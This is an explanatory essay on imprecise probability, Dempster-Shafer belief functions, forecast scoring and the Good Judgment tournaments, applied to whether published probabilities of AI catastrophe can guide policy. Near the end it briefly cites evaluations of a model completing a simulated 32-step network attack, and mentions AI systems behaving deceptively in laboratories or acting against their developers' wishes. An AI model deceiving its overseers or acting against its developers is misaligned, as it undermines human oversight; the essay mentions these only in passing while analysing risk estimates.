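Many people are not indifferent between a known 50% chance and an unknown chance that averages 50%, though they should be if only the average matters for a single draw. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes the standard example, an urn with 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one marble, and each winning bet pays $100.

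| Bet | Winning marbles | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 30 | $33 |
| Blue | 0 to 60 | $0 to $67 |
| Red or yellow | 30 to 90 | $33 to $100 |
| Blue or yellow | 60 | $67 |

Many people prefer "red" to "blue", and also prefer "blue or yellow" to "red or yellow". Each time they choose the bet with the known chance. But no probabilities fit both choices:

1. Someone who prefers "red" to "blue" must consider red more likely than blue, so r > b.
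2. Someone who prefers "blue or yellow" to "red or yellow" must have b + y > r + y, so b > r.
3. These can't both be true.

Another version has two urns, one with 50 red balls and 50 black, and the other with 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. EconPort, an economics teaching site, describes people who choose the known urn whichever colour they have to bet on. If they were acting on probabilities, they would have to consider red and black each less than 50% likely in the unknown urn, which is inconsistent because the two probabilities must add up to 100%.

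Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that many reasonable people want to choose this way even though it violates the statistician Leonard Savage's rules of rational choice. He considered their behaviour deliberate and orderly, and thought a simple decision rule could describe it. Later experiments have often found the same pattern, but some suggest that it is less common than its fame implies.

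There are two good reasons to doubt that preferring the known urn is rational. First, Howard Raiffa replied to Daniel Ellsberg that anyone facing the unknown urn can toss a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on. That gives a 50% chance of winning whatever the mixture, so it makes no sense to pay extra for the known urn. This argument seems decisive for someone who can choose the colour, but it doesn't help someone who must bet on red. Second, the preference may come from misplaced suspicion. Outside a laboratory, a person who offers you a bet on an urn that only he has seen may well have filled it to make you lose. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein think people carry this suspicion into situations where it isn't warranted.

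### A range in place of a number

A more sympathetic response is that the people in Ellsberg's example don't have a single probability for blue. Weirich, in *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities*, calls a probability *imprecise* if no single number accurately describes it. Thinking harder may not make the probability precise, because it can't supply missing information.

The usual model of imprecise probability is a set of ordinary probability assignments, which the encyclopedia compares to a committee inside one person's head. In the urn example, every member gives red a probability of 1/3, but their probabilities for blue range from 0 to 2/3, and each gives yellow whatever is left. When the person learns something, every member updates by conditioning. The model distinguishes Ann's fair coin from a coin about which someone knows nothing, because every member gives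 heads 50% for Ann's coin, while their probabilities for the other coin range from 0% to 100%.

A committee whose members disagree needs a rule for making decisions. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed one, known as *maxmin*, in 1989. The committee takes the lowest expected value that any member gives each option, then chooses the option whose lowest value is highest. In the table, this rule picks "red" over "blue" ($33 to $0) and "blue or yellow" over "red or yellow" ($67 to $33), which is the pair of choices that no single probability could fit.

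Maxmin is extremely cautious. It ranks a bet that pays $1 on red above one that pays $1 million on blue, because one member gives blue a probability of zero. The philosopher Isaac Levi's rule, one of several discussed in Bradley's thesis on decisions under scientific uncertainty, allows any option that is best according to at least one member. That permits the million-dollar bet, but the rule often permits several options without choosing between them.

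### Do ranges behave sensibly?

Learning something can widen the range of your credence. Suppose a friend picks a claim about which you know nothing. She writes the claim on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. She then covers the heads and tails markings and tosses the coin, and you see the claim facing up. Before you looked, your credence in heads was exactly 50%. Now you know that the coin landed heads if and only if the claim is true. Your credence in the claim ranges from 0% to 100%, so your credence in heads now does too.

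The range for heads would also have widened to 0% to 100% if you had seen the denial. The philosopher Roger White objects that if you know your credence will be 0% to 100% whichever side you see, it should be 0% to 100% already. The best reply is that each committee member still learns correctly. A member who gives the claim 90% will give heads 90% on seeing the claim and 10% on seeing the denial, which averages to 50%. The two outcomes therefore leave the committee in different states, even though the range for heads is the same.

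That explains the widening, but the widening can still lead to worse decisions. Suppose a ticket that pays $100 if the coin landed heads costs $40. Before you look, the ticket's expected value is $50 under every member, so you would buy it. After you look, its expected value is zero under one member, so maxmin tells you to refuse. You would then be better off not looking, even though looking is free. Levi's rule doesn't require you to refuse, so the problem may be maxmin rather than the range.

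A range can also fail to narrow, a related problem known as *belief inertia*. Evidence that favours a claim by ten to one moves a member of the range from 1% to 9%, but a member at 0% or 100% stays where it is. A range of 0% to 100% therefore never narrows, however much ordinary evidence there is. The statistician Peter Walley accepted this and recommended starting with slightly narrower ranges, which evidence can narrow further. In *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, Vallinder treats the problem as a more general one for people who include every credence compatible with their evidence. It is hard to see how they could exclude some of those credences without relying on the kind of opinion that ranges were supposed to avoid.

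The philosopher Adam Elga objected to representing uncertainty with ranges of probabilities, using two bets on a coin of unknown bias. One loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the other wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. But if someone's range for heads is 0% to 100%, each bet on its own could have an expected value anywhere from −$10 to $15, so she might refuse both. Elga thought no decision rule for ranges could prevent this, and concluded that credences should be precise. The encyclopedia reports that Chandler and others found a rule that does, as Elga later acknowledged. A maxmin chooser, who picks the option with the highest minimum expected value, can also plan ahead and take both bets if she knows both are coming.

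Choosing where a probability range should end is difficult in practice. If 10% for an AI catastrophe is too precise, "2% to 30%" replaces one number that is hard to justify with two. Giving a range may still be more honest, provided its author explains which values it excludes and why.

### Belief and Plausibility

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), the CSET brief that uses the die with three hidden faces, proposes another way to show how much is unknown, based on a theory that Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. In this theory, *belief* is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and *plausibility* is 100% minus the strength of the evidence against it.

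Three of the die's six faces are visible, one with a star and two blank. Belief in a star is therefore 1/6, and Plausibility is 4/6 because two faces are certainly blank. The gap of 3/6 is ignorance about the hidden faces. Lohn also gives 1/3 as a reasonable probability of a star, because one of the three visible faces has one. This assumes that the hidden faces are like the visible ones. If each hidden face were equally likely to be a star or blank, the probability would be (1 + 1.5)/6, or about 42%.

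Lohn writes an expert's opinion as three numbers that add up to 1: the evidence for a catastrophe (C), the evidence against it (N), and ignorance. He calculates the probability as C/(C + N), which leaves ignorance out. Two very different states of knowledge can then give the same 25%:

| | Well-informed expert | Almost ignorant expert |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for, evidence against, ignorance | 0.25, 0.75, 0 | 0.001, 0.003, 0.996 |
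| Belief | 25% | 0.1% |
| Plausibility | 25% | 99.7% |
| Probability by Lohn's formula | 25% | 25% |
| Probability if ignorance is split evenly | 25% | 49.9% |

The last row, which is not Lohn's, shows how much the almost ignorant expert's 25% depends on the formula, since hardly any of it comes from evidence. Lohn also points out that two groups could have the same Belief in a catastrophe even if their probabilities differ by a factor of 250. They would then disagree only about the evidence against a catastrophe and how much they don't know.

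This is a useful way to discover what people disagree about, but it is less clear what an expert would mean by reporting 99.6% ignorance. A probability can be interpreted through bets. For ignorance, Lohn suggests asking what fraction of the necessary information the expert has, but someone who is missing information usually can't tell how much there is. A claim can also have high Plausibility just because little is known about it. If we know almost nothing about advanced AI, it is 99.7% plausible that it will cause a catastrophe, and it could be just as plausible that it will cure every disease. A government that acted on Plausibility alone would have to prepare for both.

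### Combining witnesses who disagree

The theory also has a rule for combining independent sources. In Lohn's example, Mrs Peacock is 80% reliable and accuses Colonel Mustard of a murder, while Miss Scarlett is 75% reliable and accuses Professor Plum. "Unreliable" here means that a witness's testimony provides no information, not that she is lying. If there was only one murderer, the witnesses can't both be reliable.

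| Who is reliable? | Before allowing for the conflict | After Dempster's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60 | Impossible |
| Only Mrs Peacock (Mustard did it) | 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20 | 0.20/0.40 = 50% |
| Only Miss Scarlett (Plum did it) | 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 | 0.15/0.40 = 37.5% |
| Neither | 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 | 0.05/0.40 = 12.5% |

Dempster's rule discards the impossible case and scales up the others until they total 100%. Belief in Mustard's guilt is 50%, and its Plausibility is 62.5%, because he might also be guilty if neither witness is reliable.

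When sources conflict strongly, discarding the conflict can give strange results. In an example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives 1% to a brain tumour. Another is 99% sure of concussion and also gives 1% to a tumour. A tumour is the only diagnosis both doctors consider possible, so combining their opinions with Dempster's rule gives it 100%, although each doctor thought it very unlikely.

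Defenders reply that the doctors caused this by ruling out each other's diagnosis completely, and that multiplying their probabilities in the ordinary way would give the same answer. If we treat each doctor as only 90% reliable, the combined Belief in a tumour falls to about 1%, with about 47% each for meningitis and concussion. But it is worrying that such a small change in reliability can move the answer from 100% to 1%. Yager's rule, an alternative that Lohn describes, counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives a tumour a Belief of only 0.01% and leaves nearly everything else unknown. Lohn acknowledges that the choice of rule can produce strange and varied results, and that no rule is always best.

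Dempster's rule and Yager's rule also require independent sources, which is a serious problem for forecasts about AI. In Lohn's example, two experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe and have no evidence against it. Combining their views gives a Belief of 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%. Ten independent experts at 15% each would give 80%. If all ten had read the same paper, the 80% would count that paper's argument ten times. For experts who share their evidence, Lohn recommends a method closer to averaging, which would keep the combined figure at 15%.

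## Testing probabilities given to one-off events

In the murder example, Lohn assumes that Mrs Peacock is 80% reliable. In practice, someone would have to find out how often her earlier accusations were right. We can check people who forecast one-off events in the same way. A forecaster who gave a 30% chance to Greece leaving the euro in 2015 may also have given 30% to a ceasefire, a resignation and a hundred other events, and we can count how many of these events happened.

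Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* relies on forecasters' track records. His example is Samotsvety, a forecasting team that might give a president a 17% probability of being impeached. According to Alexander, about 17% of the events to which the team gives that probability happen. An oil trader who needs to allow for an impeachment would therefore do better in the long run using the team's number than using 38% or a random number.

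Grouping a person's predictions by the probability she gave them improves on Reichenbach's idea of treating all of her decisions as one long series. If she gives 90% to events that happen half the time and 50% to events that happen 90% of the time, her overall success rate can still match what she expected, but the errors are obvious within each group.

### Calibration and scores

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events happen about as often as forecast, so that, for example, about 20% of the events given a 20% chance happen. When there are few forecasts, luck can move this proportion well away from 20%. If a calibrated forecaster gives each of 50 unrelated events a 20% chance, we expect 10 to happen, but anything from 5 to 15 would be unremarkable.

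Calibration doesn't require much knowledge. If half the events on a list happen, someone who gave each one a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated but hasn't told us which ones were more likely. A *scoring rule* is a formula that grades a forecast once the outcome is known, and the common ones reward both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 60% scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if the event happens and 0.6² = 0.36 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. (Some researchers add the squared errors for the event and for its not happening, which doubles every score. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) uses that version.)

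The *logarithmic score* is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Higher scores are better, and a perfect score is 0. A forecaster who gave 60% to an event that happened scores ln 0.6, or about −0.51.

Suppose four people forecast the same 20 events, ten of which happen. Cora says 50% every time. The other three agree on which ten are likely and which ten are unlikely. Nine of the "likely" events and one of the "unlikely" ones happen.

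| | "Likely" events | "Unlikely" events | Calibrated? | Average Brier score | Average logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 50% | 50% | Yes | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| Dan | 70% | 30% | No, too cautious | 0.13 | −0.44 |
| Eve | 90% | 10% | Yes | 0.09 | −0.33 |
| Finn | 100% | 0% | No, too confident | 0.10 | −∞ |

Cora is better calibrated than Dan, but Dan is far more useful. The Brier score of each group of events is the sum of two parts:

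(forecast − share that happened)² + share that happened × (1 − share that happened)

The first part measures miscalibration, and is 0 for Cora and 0.04 for Dan. The second part is small when the forecaster has sorted the events into groups in which nearly all or nearly none of them happen. It is 0.25 for Cora and 0.09 for Dan. Finn does almost as well as Eve on the Brier score, but his penalty under the logarithmic score is infinite because he gave 0% to an event that happened.

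### Why honesty gives the best expected score

A scoring rule would be of little use if people could improve their expected scores by misreporting their credences. Suppose your credence in an event is p and you report q. Your expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on your report, and the first is smallest when q = p, so you expect the lowest score when you report your actual credence. With a credence of 70%, you expect a score of 0.21 if you report 70%, 0.25 if you report 50% and 0.30 if you report 100%. A rule with this property is called *strictly proper*, and the logarithmic score is also strictly proper.

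Squaring the error makes the scoring rule proper, meaning that forecasters expect their best score when they report their actual credence. If the score were the distance between forecast and outcome, someone with a credence of 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 from reporting 70% but only 0.30 from reporting 100%, so the rule would reward exaggeration. Even a proper rule doesn't guarantee honesty in a contest with one prize, because an entrant who needs to beat hundreds of others may prefer a few bold guesses to a good average score.

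Scores also depend on the difficulty of the questions. A person who forecasts only sunrises will have a nearly perfect Brier score, so a fair comparison requires people to answer the same questions.

### The Good Judgment tournaments

From 2011, IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, sponsored geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Five university-based groups competed, as Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) describe in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*. Their group, the Good Judgment Project, won. It recruited volunteers and randomly assigned some to an hour of training in probability and some to work in teams. Training and teamwork both improved accuracy.

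The questions included who would win Russia's 2012 presidential election and whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a certain date. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) call these events unique, and note that John Stuart Mill and Keynes, among others, doubted that anyone could give such events probabilities.

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) analysed 888,328 of the project's forecasts, which 1,832 people made on 380 yes-or-no questions between 2011 and 2015. The average Brier score was 0.189 for untrained people working alone and 0.136 for trained people in teams. Saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25, but that is a low standard, because if only a fifth of the events on a list happen, someone who says 20% every time will score 0.16.

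The "superforecasters", whom the project picked each year from the top 2% of performers, scored 0.093. Some people will come top of any large contest by luck, and their later results should fall back towards the average. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (2015) reports that this didn't happen in either of two successive years. Luck alone is therefore a poor explanation of their continued success, though some of it may have come from the elite teams the project put them in.

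### How precise can a forecast usefully be?

Friedman and his co-authors tested the common complaint that nobody can judge politics finely enough to give a figure like 37%, and that "unlikely" would be more honest. They rounded the forecasts and scored them again. To imitate the terms "low", "medium" and "high", for example, they divided the scale into three equal parts and moved every forecast to the middle of its part, so that anything above 67% became 83.3%. If the extra detail was noise, rounding should not have made the scores worse. The table shows how much worse the average Brier score became.

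| | Seven equal parts | Three equal parts | Two equal parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained teams | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The percentages for superforecasters are large partly because their original scores were so good. A forecast of 2% scores 0.0004 if the event doesn't happen, while the same forecast rounded to 25% scores 0.0625. Superforecasters' losses were still substantial on the median question, at 10%, 55% and 142%.

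By Friedman and colleagues' measure, the average superforecaster could reliably distinguish about 11 levels of probability, each roughly nine percentage points wide. That would put 20% and 23% on the same level, so the result doesn't fully support Alexander's claim that even the last digit of a superforecaster's 23% adds information. But the measure is deliberately cautious, and it gives more levels for people who answered more questions, so 11 isn't an upper limit on anyone's precision.

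Rounding improved forecasts in one case. When ordinary forecasters gave an event a probability below 14% or above 86%, rounding the forecast towards the middle slightly improved the median Brier score and improved the logarithmic score by more. Forecasters who were nearly certain were evidently wrong too often, which matters for anyone who wants to use very small probabilities.

These results show that numerical probabilities for one-off political events can be informative. But they apply to near-term questions, since people made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed. All the participants also gave numbers, so the study doesn't compare them with analysts who think in words from the start.

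### Forecasts of progress in AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, ran a tournament in which 169 subject experts and superforecasters answered questions about threats to humanity, including AI. Their estimates of extinction risk can't be scored, but 38 of the 172 questions have since been settled, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

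Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on these 38 questions, and both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. But the individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but it still did not beat the formula that extended the trend.

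Both groups underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they gave to what happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

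If these four outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a probability of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. But all four depended on how fast AI systems in general improved, so it is fairer to count them as one bad miss than four. The forecasters were not cautious about every technology. Their median forecasts of how much carbon dioxide would be captured directly from the air in 2024 were at least 30 times too high.

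The Forecasting Research Institute's more recent surveys show a similar pattern. In late 2025 it asked a panel of experts how well the best AI system would do in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median forecast was 14%, rising to 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, so the difference between 14% and 33% is about three problems. The result was still a surprise, but a smaller one than reaching the 2030 forecast five years early would suggest.

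In spring 2026 the panel forecast a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The measure is the length of software task that a system completes 80% of the time, where length is the time a human expert would need. It stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

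These two results are about best guesses, which can be too low even when the forecaster is well calibrated. An expert whose median was 14% might have given a 20% chance of reaching 33%. But repeated errors in the same direction suggest a bias, and people who regularly underestimate AI progress could in principle correct for it, because these questions are resolved within months.

### Does skill carry over to different questions?

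The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* accepts that good forecasters are calibrated but denies that this supports the probabilities they give for human extinction from AI. It argues that calibration is a property of a forecaster's overall policy, not of any one estimate, and that forecasters achieve it on questions with short deadlines, a history of similar events and regular corrections, none of which exists for human extinction.

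The point about policies applies to every forecast, including a 30% chance of rain tomorrow. A forecaster's good record supports a new forecast only if the new question resembles the old ones in the ways that affect the forecaster's accuracy. Deciding which resemblances matter is the reference class problem applied to forecasts instead of events.

Some evidence suggests that forecasters' skill depends on the subject. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined 111 questions about AI on the forecasting site Metaculus, of which 69 had clear answers by June 2023. The site's forecasts had an average logarithmic score of 0.70 on the AI questions, compared with 2.17 on all its questions that asked for a quantity, according to a forum version of the analysis. Higher scores are better, and a score above 0 beats a forecast that treats all answers as equally likely.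 About 70% of the AI forecasts scored above 0. The forecasters therefore had some skill at AI questions, but apparently less than usual, although the AI questions may have been harder.

The 2022 tournament allowed a more direct test. If accuracy on short-term questions indicated good judgement about extinction, we might expect the most accurate participants to favour either high or low estimates of the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of extinction risk. We therefore can't use these records to decide whose estimates to believe, although some people may still have better judgement about extinction than others.

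### Answers that come too late

A forecast about 2100 can't be scored until then, so the forecaster can't learn from it and nobody can use the result to decide whom to trust. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) gives slow feedback as one reason ordinary forecasting tournaments work poorly for existential risk. Another is that good short-term substitutes for the long-term outcome are hard to find.

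Prizes for forecasting extinction have the same problem as bets on it, because people can collect only if humanity survives. If it does survive, the best forecast was 0%, so a proper scoring rule, which rewards honest forecasts of elections, rewards entrants for understating the risk of extinction.

*Reciprocal scoring* avoids waiting for the outcome by asking forecasters to predict one another. In a simple version, organisers divide people into two groups and reward each person for getting close to the other group's median forecast. If you expect the other group to work hard and get near the truth, and you have no better way to guess what they will say, you do best by working out the truth yourself. Researchers tried it on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, and the forecasts were as good as those from ordinary scoring.

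The weakness is that the score measures agreement. Suppose everyone in both groups says 3% because a well-known report gave that figure. They all get perfect scores, as they would have if everyone had said 0.03% or 30%. Someone with excellent evidence for 12% would get a worse score by reporting it, unless she expected the other group to have found the same evidence.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this criticism in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. The 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring for its long-term questions, and its published medians are now obvious numbers for future participants to copy. Reciprocal scoring probably works best where people can find strong evidence if they try, as they could with Covid policies. Where evidence is scarce, predicting what other people will say is easier than finding out what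 is true.

### Can anyone detect an exaggerated small risk?

Even when the answers come quickly, small probabilities are hard to check because most of the events never happen. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this makes a habit of overestimating small risks "simply empirically undetectable". They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer different sets of questions. The true probabilities in each set are spread evenly from 0 to 1. F always reports the true probability, and G does too, except that G never goes below 1%. They say that for a 95% chance that F gets the better score, we would need about a hundred million forecasts from each with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score.

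Their footnote explains the calculation, in which ε is G's minimum, 0.01. The two forecasters differ on only 1% of questions, and only slightly on those, so F's average advantage is roughly ε² for the logarithmic score and ε³ for the Brier score. Luck makes each person's scores vary much more than that, with an estimated variance of about 0.1. The number of forecasts needed is proportional to the variance divided by the square of the advantage, so it is roughly 1/ε⁴, or 10⁸, for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶, or 10¹², for the Brier score.

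Narayanan and Kapoor leave out constant factors, which we can put back. If D is F's average advantage and V is the variance of one person's scores, then

N ≈ 1.645² × 2V/D²

The 1.645 is used because 5% of the bell curve's area lies more than 1.645 standard deviations below the average. The factor of 2 appears because luck adds noise to both forecasters' scores. For the logarithmic score, D is ε²/4 and V is 0.25, so N is about 2 billion. For the Brier score, D is ε³/3 and V is about 0.04, so N is about 2 trillion. The original figures were, if anything, too low.

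But nearly all of that noise comes from the decision to give F and G different questions. F might get a worse score because of some surprising election results that G never had to forecast. If they answer the *same* questions, they give identical answers to 99% of them, and their luck on those cancels exactly. We then need only the variance of the difference between their scores, which for the logarithmic score is about 0.000025 per question:

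N ≈ 1.645² × 0.000025/0.000025² ≈ 110,000

The variance and the advantage D happen to be almost equal here. The Brier score gives a similar number. The bell curve is a rough approximation here, and a more exact calculation raises the figure for the logarithmic score to about 140,000, which is still hundreds of times smaller than a hundred million.

Most of those questions are still wasted, because F and G differ only when the true probability is below 1%. If we ask only questions in that range, about 1,000 are enough.

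| Set-up | Forecasts needed, logarithmic score | Forecasts needed, Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions, as Narayanan and Kapoor calculate | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| Different questions, with constant factors included | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| Same questions | roughly 100,000 | roughly 100,000 |
| Same questions, all with true probabilities below 1% | roughly 1,000 | roughly 1,000 |

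A sample of 1,000 events is about right. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1%, about 5 of the events should happen, whereas G's probability of 1% for each implies 10. If the expected number is 5, ten or more events happen only about 3% of the time.

Larger exaggerations are easier to detect. If G says 1% about events whose true probability is one in a million, 300 questions are enough to detect the exaggeration, because there is only about a 5% chance that none of 300 unrelated events would happen if each had a probability of 1%. If someone says 1 in 10,000 about the same events, detecting the exaggeration would take about 30,000 questions.

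A thousand questions is a large but plausible number. ForecastBench, which tests how well AI systems predict events, takes 250 questions from forecasting platforms every two weeks, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* At that rate, collecting 100,000 questions would take about 15 years, and 1,000 about two months. Most of these questions aren't about very unlikely events, though, and organisers would have to write suitable ones without knowing the true probabilities. The events would also need to be largely unrelated. A thousand questions about banks failing next year, for example, might all depend on whether there is a financial crisis.

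Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that the logarithmic score pushes forecasters to exaggerate. If an event happens, a forecaster who said one in a million loses about 9 points more than one who said 1%, and it takes more than 900 events that don't happen to make up the difference. They conclude that a forecaster who is unsure should report the higher end of her range. But the score is proper, so it rewards reporting the average of the possible chances, as they acknowledge in a footnote. If she considers 1% and one in a million equally likely, that average is about 0.5%. She isn't exaggerating if she reports it, because it is her credence in the event.

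Organisers could detect a general habit of inflating small risks by asking many people the same thousand questions about unlikely events. The test wouldn't show how accurate people's forecasts of extinction are. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unlikely events of many kinds, and none of them happens. She has probably been inflating small risks, which is a reason to doubt her 1% for extinction from AI as well. But if that 1% comes from an argument about AI that played no part in her other forecasts, her record on the 300 events is very weak evidence about whether the argument is right.

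## Probabilities for the course of advanced AI

Some probabilities about AI come from counting outcomes. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. One of its tests simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first reconnaissance to full control, which AISI thinks would take a human about 20 hours. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*.

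### What a success rate measures

Ten attempts are a series of trials, so the 30% is a relative frequency. It is only a rough guide to the model's chance of success. If that chance were below about 7%, three or more successes would happen less than 2.5% of the time. If it were above about 65%, three or fewer successes would be just as rare. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 7% to 65%. (The simpler formula used earlier for coins is unreliable for so few trials.)

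In May AISI reported that a newer version of the same model had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. The rate had doubled, but luck could easily explain that. If the two versions were equally capable, the newer one would get at least six of their nine combined successes about 18% of the time. A second simulated attack provides better evidence of improvement, because no model had completed it before and the newer version did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

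Besides the 80% measure mentioned in the forecasts of AI progress, METR publishes a *50% time horizon*, the task length at which a system succeeds half the time. To estimate it, METR gives the system many tasks, fits a curve showing how its success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

A time horizon of two hours means that a system is expected to solve about half of the two-hour tasks in a particular collection. Its chance on each task may not be 50%, because it might always solve half of them and never solve the rest, much as Bob's trick coin lands the same way every time. Von Mises similarly said that the death rate among insured men applies to the group, not to each man. A different collection of tasks might give a different horizon.

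### Why these rates don't add up to a chance of catastrophe

According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, the simulated networks had no active defenders or security monitoring. If criminals made ten attempts on real companies, each with an independent 30% chance of success, the probability of at least one success would be 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. But all ten could fail if ordinary monitoring catches this kind of attack, and the test provides no evidence on whether it does.

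A successful attack on one company is also very far from human extinction. To estimate the chance of extinction from test results, we would need to know who uses such systems, what they attack, how the victims respond and whether later systems act against their developers' wishes. Test runs don't provide frequencies for most of these steps, and some depend on decisions that governments will make after seeing the results.

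The Cosmos Institute describes this gap as one between *proximate* and *ultimate* estimates. During the Covid pandemic, researchers put proximate figures such as hospitalisation rates into epidemiological models and could check the models' predictions against the number of deaths. AI researchers also have proximate figures, such as how often an AI system behaves deceptively in a laboratory, but no tested model that turns these into a probability of extinction.

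### The published estimates

People have published probabilities for an AI catastrophe anyway, often called *P(doom)*. The best-documented ones come from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives both the medians and the spread of their answers.

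*Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) reports a 2022 survey that asked 738 AI experts a looser question, about the long-run effect of advanced AI. The newest figure comes from Kauk (2026), *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, which gave an existing survey question to 241 language models from 33 developers.

| Who answered | What the question was about | Answer |
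|---|---|---|
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 3%; the middle half ran from 0.25% to 12% |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 0.38%; three-quarters said 1% or less |
| 738 AI experts, 2022 | Long-run effect "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" | Median 5% |
| 241 language models, 2026 | Existential risk from AI | 10% |

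The survey's 5% and the tournament's 3% are answers to different questions. The survey question has no deadline, and an outcome can be extremely bad without killing everyone. Someone could consistently give 5% to the survey question and 0.5% to the tournament question.

Every human estimate in the table is a credence, so a median of 3% means that half of the AI experts had a credence of 3% or less. It is debatable whether language models have credences. Even if they do, the 241 models learned from much of the same text, so their estimates are far from independent. Kauk found that letting the models reason for longer barely changed their estimates but widened their stated uncertainty, mostly towards higher risk.

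Individual estimates vary even more. The Cosmos Institute lists the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky at 95% or more, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton at 10% to 20% and the investor Marc Andreessen at 0%. It compares these forecasters to cardiologists who disagree about whether the same scans show a 0.1% or a 99% probability of heart failure. Lohn's factor of 250 between a sceptical group and a concerned one equals the ratio of 25% to 0.1%. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, few participants in the 2022 tournament changed their minds, and a follow-up study traced many disagreements to differences in worldview that go beyond AI.

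Wording matters just as much for estimates of timing. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their essay, more than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus gave a combined probability of 96% to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The question defined parity by performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% but thought it was little evidence of whether AI would transform the economy, let alone end humanity.

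### No cases, no theory, no proven skill

Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that probabilities for one-off events are meaningless. They object to basing public policy on this one. Their argument has four premises:

1. A probability can justify public policy only if it rests on similar past cases, on a tested theory or on the forecaster's proven skill at such questions.
2. No past cases are similar enough to extinction from AI.
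3. No tested theory covers it.
4. No forecaster has proven skill at predicting it.
5. So no probability of extinction from AI can justify public policy.

The first premise comes from a view about democracy. A government that forbids companies to release their AI models openly places a burden on them, so it must be able to give reasons they could accept, whereas a bookmaker doesn't owe anyone an explanation of the odds on a horse.

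For the second premise, they consider the past cases that people have proposed, such as extinctions of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. They argue that we can't tell from any of these whether anyone will build an AI system far more capable than humans, or whether people would lose control of it. For the third, they point out that people who try to calculate when such systems will arrive often assume that an AI needs about as much computation as a human brain. That assumption is much shakier than those behind estimates of asteroid impacts, and it has no bearing on loss of control.

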